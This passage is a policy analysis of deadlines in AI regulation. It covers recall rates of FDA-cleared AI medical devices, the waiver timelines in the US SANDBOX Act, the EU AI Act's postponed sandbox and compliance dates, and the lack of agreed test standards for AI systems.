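Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of the devices, or 6.3%, and some of them several times, which gave 182 recalls in all. These were the main causes, as the makers reported them:

| Cause | Recalls | Units affected |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic or measurement error | 109 | 935,063 |
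| Function delayed or lost | 44 | 755,647 |
| Physical hazard | 14 | 8,192 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 | 76,257 |

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance. Lee and colleagues put this at about double the rate for all 510(k) devices, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Their benchmark covers devices that the FDA authorised between 2008 and 2017, while many of the AI devices were new. A device cleared in early 2024 had been on sale for less than a year by that November, so any recall it had was an early one. The share also counts recalls and not devices, so one device with many recalls can have a large effect on it. Of the devices, 96.6% had no recall in their first year, and 91.8% had none in their first five.

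Lee and colleagues found that devices with no clinical validation reported in the FDA's public summaries had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found the same direction of effect in 903 devices. Both studies draw on FDA-authorised devices, so their samples must overlap heavily, and the second adds less confirmation than it seems to.

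Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early. Large companies also sell more units, so more users can find faults, and they may be better at reporting them.

A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers, even though they come from the FDA's own public databases.

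None of this shows that the 90-day limit caused any recall. Lee and colleagues did not record how long each review took, and nearly all the devices faced the same limit, so there was no slower group to compare them with. A simpler explanation than haste for the missing validation is that the law did not require a clinical trial, so reviewers would have had the same limited evidence even with a full year.

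Researchers could test the time limit directly by checking whether devices cleared close to day 90 had more recalls, as they did with drugs. The 60 recalled devices are more than twice the number of troubled drugs in Carpenter's corrected 2008 figures. But the clock pauses while a file is back with the company, and the public record shows only when the FDA received the file and when it made a decision, not how long the pauses lasted.

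Tinglong Dai, who co-wrote the study, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. In a statement quoted by Optometry Times (2025), Dai proposed either human studies before clearance or "approvals that expire unless the evidence shows they actually work". With an expiring approval, the deadline binds the company rather than the regulator, and the product comes off the market if nothing happens. Useful programs could still enter hospitals quickly and somebody would have to study them, but the FDA would then have to read the results for hundreds of devices a year.

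### The SANDBOX Act

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the SANDBOX Act on September 10, 2025. The bill, whose text is in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), would set deadlines that apply to federal rules in general. It would give the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) a year to open a regulatory sandbox for AI, a scheme in which companies try out products under supervision with some of the usual rules relaxed. A company would ask OSTP to waive particular rules, and OSTP would pass the request to the agencies that enforce them.

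| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| OSTP sends the request to each agency concerned | 14 days |
| The agency approves or refuses | 90 days, and it may ask once for 30 more |
| The company revises a request that the agency would approve with changes | 60 days |
| The agency reviews the revised request | 60 days |
| OSTP decides an appeal against a refusal | 60 days |
| After approval, OSTP sends the company a written agreement | 45 days |

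If an agency misses its deadline, the OSTP director "shall presume" that the agency head does not object, and "may proceed with the application". This is slightly weaker than deemed approval, because the waiver does not take effect automatically. The director decides whether to proceed, and the company still needs a written agreement with the director and the agency head. It is unclear what would happen if an agency head who never responded also declined to sign.

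The agreement has a worse gap. Its terms are meant to reduce the risks the agency listed in its decision, but if the agency stayed silent, there is no such list. The warning a company must give its customers also relies partly on that list. The February 2026 bill on car exemptions had a similar gap.

The bill's paperwork requirements also favour waivers. An agency that refuses one must explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why it could not approve part of the request or ask for changes. Approving a waiver requires less writing, and not responding requires none. NHTSA officials who run out of time have reason to refuse, but under this bill refusing would take the most work.

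A company that is refused a waiver can appeal to the OSTP director. The director can also request waivers without a company's request, and Lawfare points out that if such a request were refused, OSTP could appeal and decide the appeal itself. Any company could apply to use a waiver obtained this way, so one decision might lift a rule for an entire industry.

A waiver would last two years, and the director would have to renew it up to four times, for ten years in all, unless circumstances had materially changed or the company was breaking its agreement. Between renewals, the director could revoke a waiver only for a breach, and only after giving the company 30 days to fix it. If a product turned out to be dangerous but its maker had kept to the agreement, the waiver would stay in force until the next renewal. Companies would, however, have to report harm within 72 hours, and customers would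 keep their existing rights to sue for damages.

The bill is broader than the talk about AI start-ups suggests, because it covers any product that contains AI and any agency rule, including rules that Congress ordered an agency to write. A robotaxi company could apparently use it to seek an exemption from the brake standard without the yearly cap of 2,500 vehicles that limits Zoox. The bill mentions testing "on a limited basis" but doesn't set a numerical limit.

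The bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *S. 2750 (119th) Bill Overview*. Like the truck bill, it lapses if Congress does not pass it by January 3, 2027.

### The argument over waivers

Cruz's case rests partly on precedent. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* cites Utah, which opened a sandbox for legal services and then, in 2021, one for all industries. It also cites more than fifty countries with sandboxes for financial services. The best figures come from Britain's financial regulator. Firms that completed its sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the scheme cut average authorisation time by 40%, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025). But the regulator chose which firms to admit, and firms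 good enough to be admitted and finish would probably have raised more money anyway.

Supporters also want predictability. The chip designer Arm endorsed the bill for bringing "clarity and predictability", according to *WTAS*, the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements. Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, told a Senate hearing that sandboxes prevent "balkanized rulemaking that chokes product adoption", as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. That report describes the ultimate aim as stopping states from imposing conflicting rules, but the bill would not do that because it covers only federal agencies' rules.

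The SANDBOX Act would help most where an old federal rule blocks an AI product for reasons unrelated to AI, as with the rule on warning triangles for stopped trucks. FMCSA took at least 21 months to refuse the beacons, and the Act would have allowed it 120 days at most. If FMCSA had missed that deadline, though, nobody would have recorded what was wrong with the two visibility tests, and those objections later shaped the conditions under which Aurora's trucks now use the beacons.

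The National Consumer Law Center says it joined a letter opposing the bill because it would let OSTP waive federal law for up to a decade. Lawfare points to another clause, under which OSTP would send Congress a yearly list of rules to repeal or amend. Congress could adopt the changes by simple majorities, with no filibuster in the Senate. A waiver granted because an agency did not respond could thus lead to the rule's repeal, based on experience reported mostly by the company that received the waiver.

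The White House separately endorsed sandboxes in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and Cruz called the bill consistent with the plan, according to Tech Policy Press. The plan is an executive document, so companies cannot enforce it and the next president could drop it.

### Europe moves its date

The EU's AI Act of 2024 required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2026. Companies may sell AI systems without entering a sandbox. A company that takes part gets supervised testing and can use the records as evidence that it complies with the Act. It faces no fines under the Act as long as it follows the regulator's guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for any damage it causes.

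Few governments were ready. According to figures from the researcher Deirdre Ahern, cited in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), only Spain had a sandbox running in August 2025, five states were building one, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans. Still only one of the 27 states had a sandbox in operation in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). The Future of Life Institute had described Denmark's as operational a year earlier, so the number may be two, depending on how much of the Act a sandbox must cover to be counted.

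The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the deadline by a year, to August 2, 2027. It appeared in the official journal on July 24, 2026, nine days before the old deadline. National governments sit in the Council, one of the two bodies that pass EU laws, so the states that were about to miss the deadline had a vote on moving it, unlike the FAA, which has no vote in Congress.

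Some of the delay came from the European Commission, which was supposed to adopt detailed rules on how the sandboxes should work but published only a draft, in December 2025, eight months before the deadline. Marcelin notes that states had to design their schemes and train staff without that guidance. Many states also lacked a national AI law. Of the 21 member states that Cullen International's *Status of national AI laws across Europe* (2026) surveyed in June, only Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia had one in force, and Finland still needed a further bill for its sandbox.

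Spain's experience suggests that a small sandbox is worth having. Its sandbox admitted 12 high-risk AI systems, and in December 2025 the Spanish authority published guidelines based on what it had learned. But 12 systems is a tiny sample of what companies will want to sell. Marcelin warns that if 27 states run sandboxes with unequal staff and strictness, companies may shop for the easiest one. The amended Act lets the EU's AI Office run its own sandbox, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. On December 4, 2026, member states agreed on nonbinding common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

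The postponement helped companies in one way. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or policing, were due to begin on the same day as the sandboxes, which would have left no time to practise. The EU moved those duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release on the final vote. Companies with stand-alone systems will now have four months to practise, if their government opens its sandbox on time.

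For most AI in Europe, then, delay has the opposite effect to its effect in the drone cases. A European company can keep selling hiring software until the duties begin, so each postponement lets it sell for longer without meeting them.

### Dates for forbidding AI

The EU has kept to its dates better for bans. The AI Act's first list of prohibited practices took effect on schedule on February 2, 2025. The July 2026 amendments added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban took effect on December 2, less than five months after adoption.

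A ban is easier to start on time because the duty falls on companies, and the law can apply before any official has written a standard or opened an office. Enforcing it does require officials, and about half of the countries in Cullen's survey were still considering laws that would name the authorities responsible for the AI Act and set out their powers and penalties. In those countries, a company that ignored the ban in December 2026 may have faced little immediate risk of punishment.

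In September 2025, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the US Senate. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to open a testing programme for the most powerful AI systems, and would forbid developers to deploy such a system unless they took part. Cruz's bill also sets a 90-day limit, but an agency that did nothing in that time would clear the way for a waiver. If the Department of Energy opened its programme late, the delay could hold up a whole class of systems, depending on how courts read the duty to take part.

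Ninety days is very little time to set up a laboratory that can test systems of that kind. Developers would press the department to open any programme at all so that they could deploy, and the easiest to open quickly would be one that checked very little, like the programme Nevada's DMV opened for driverless cars in 2012.

### Systems that change after approval

An approval applies to the product that the regulator examined, but AI developers often change their products. The FDA requires a new clearance when a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so that the maker can carry them out without applying again. This works for a program that its maker intends to retrain on more scans of the same kind, but it is less useful to a developer who does not know what the next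 version will be able to do.

Driverless cars have a milder form of the same problem. Waymo also updates its software, and its cars still drove into closed work zones after it had recalled them over that fault. NHTSA chose to grant Zoox permission in stages and widen it as the driving system matures. A regulator could do the same for AI systems, but a single deadline for the first approval would then settle little, because most of the risk would come with later versions.

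Software updates also make the safety record less clear. Lee and colleagues could not count fixes that makers had not labelled as recalls, so a company that quietly corrected a faulty program would look safer than one that announced the correction.

### General uses

The FDA's comparison depends on a device's intended use, such as finding bleeding on a brain scan. A chatbot has no single use, since somebody may ask it about a rash and then about a tax return, and there is no older device to compare it with.

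The Medical Futurist reports that no device on the FDA's list uses generative AI, which produces text or images, or a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. That count may be less certain than it sounds, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* had no label for such devices as of July 2025. The agency was encouraging makers to mention language-model functions in their public summaries so that it could identify these devices in a later update. Even so, nearly all the devices admitted under the 90-day limit do narrow jobs, so their record is little evidence of how the same limit would work for a general system. MedTech Dive (2026) describes generative AI and models with many purposes as a current challenge for device regulators.

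European legislators ran into this problem while writing their law. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was, and Parliament and the Council had to add a separate chapter for general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), updated in October 2026. The Act bases its rules for those models on what they can do. This is reasonable, but it leaves the regulator without the tool that vehicle regulators rely on most, which is limiting where a system may operate. California's DMV could keep Waymo off the freeways while letting it continue in the city, and the FAA can confine a drone company to an approved area. Regulators have no equally firm boundary for a system that answers whatever people type into it.

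### Few agreed tests

When NHTSA drafted its brake rule for cars without pedals, it could keep the existing stopping distances. The EU had no comparable standards for AI and asked the European standards bodies to write them.

The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that date and the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, which deals more with how a company manages quality than with how well its products perform. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The 2025 deadlines were the Commission's own, but the statutory dates depended on them, and the 2026 regulation cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

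The industry body writing a drone standard for the FAA knows that the drone must not hit anything, but people who write AI standards must decide what counts as failure in a hiring program before they can measure it, and they may reasonably disagree. If a legislature sets a deadline for the regulator without asking whether a test exists, it will probably have to move the date, as the EU did.

Even medical AI with strong evidence before clearance often does worse in ordinary clinics, according to a 2025 review cited by Healthcare Brew, because the patients and equipment differ from those in the trial. Congress could require follow-up data, as Lee and colleagues propose. For narrow medical software, setting a deadline for that data may be more useful than shortening the first review.

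These failures are also hard to see. If a program overlooks a tumour, the patient finds out a year later and may never learn that software was involved. That makes medical AI more like drugs than cars, and suggests that any harm from a tight deadline would come from approvals granted too easily.
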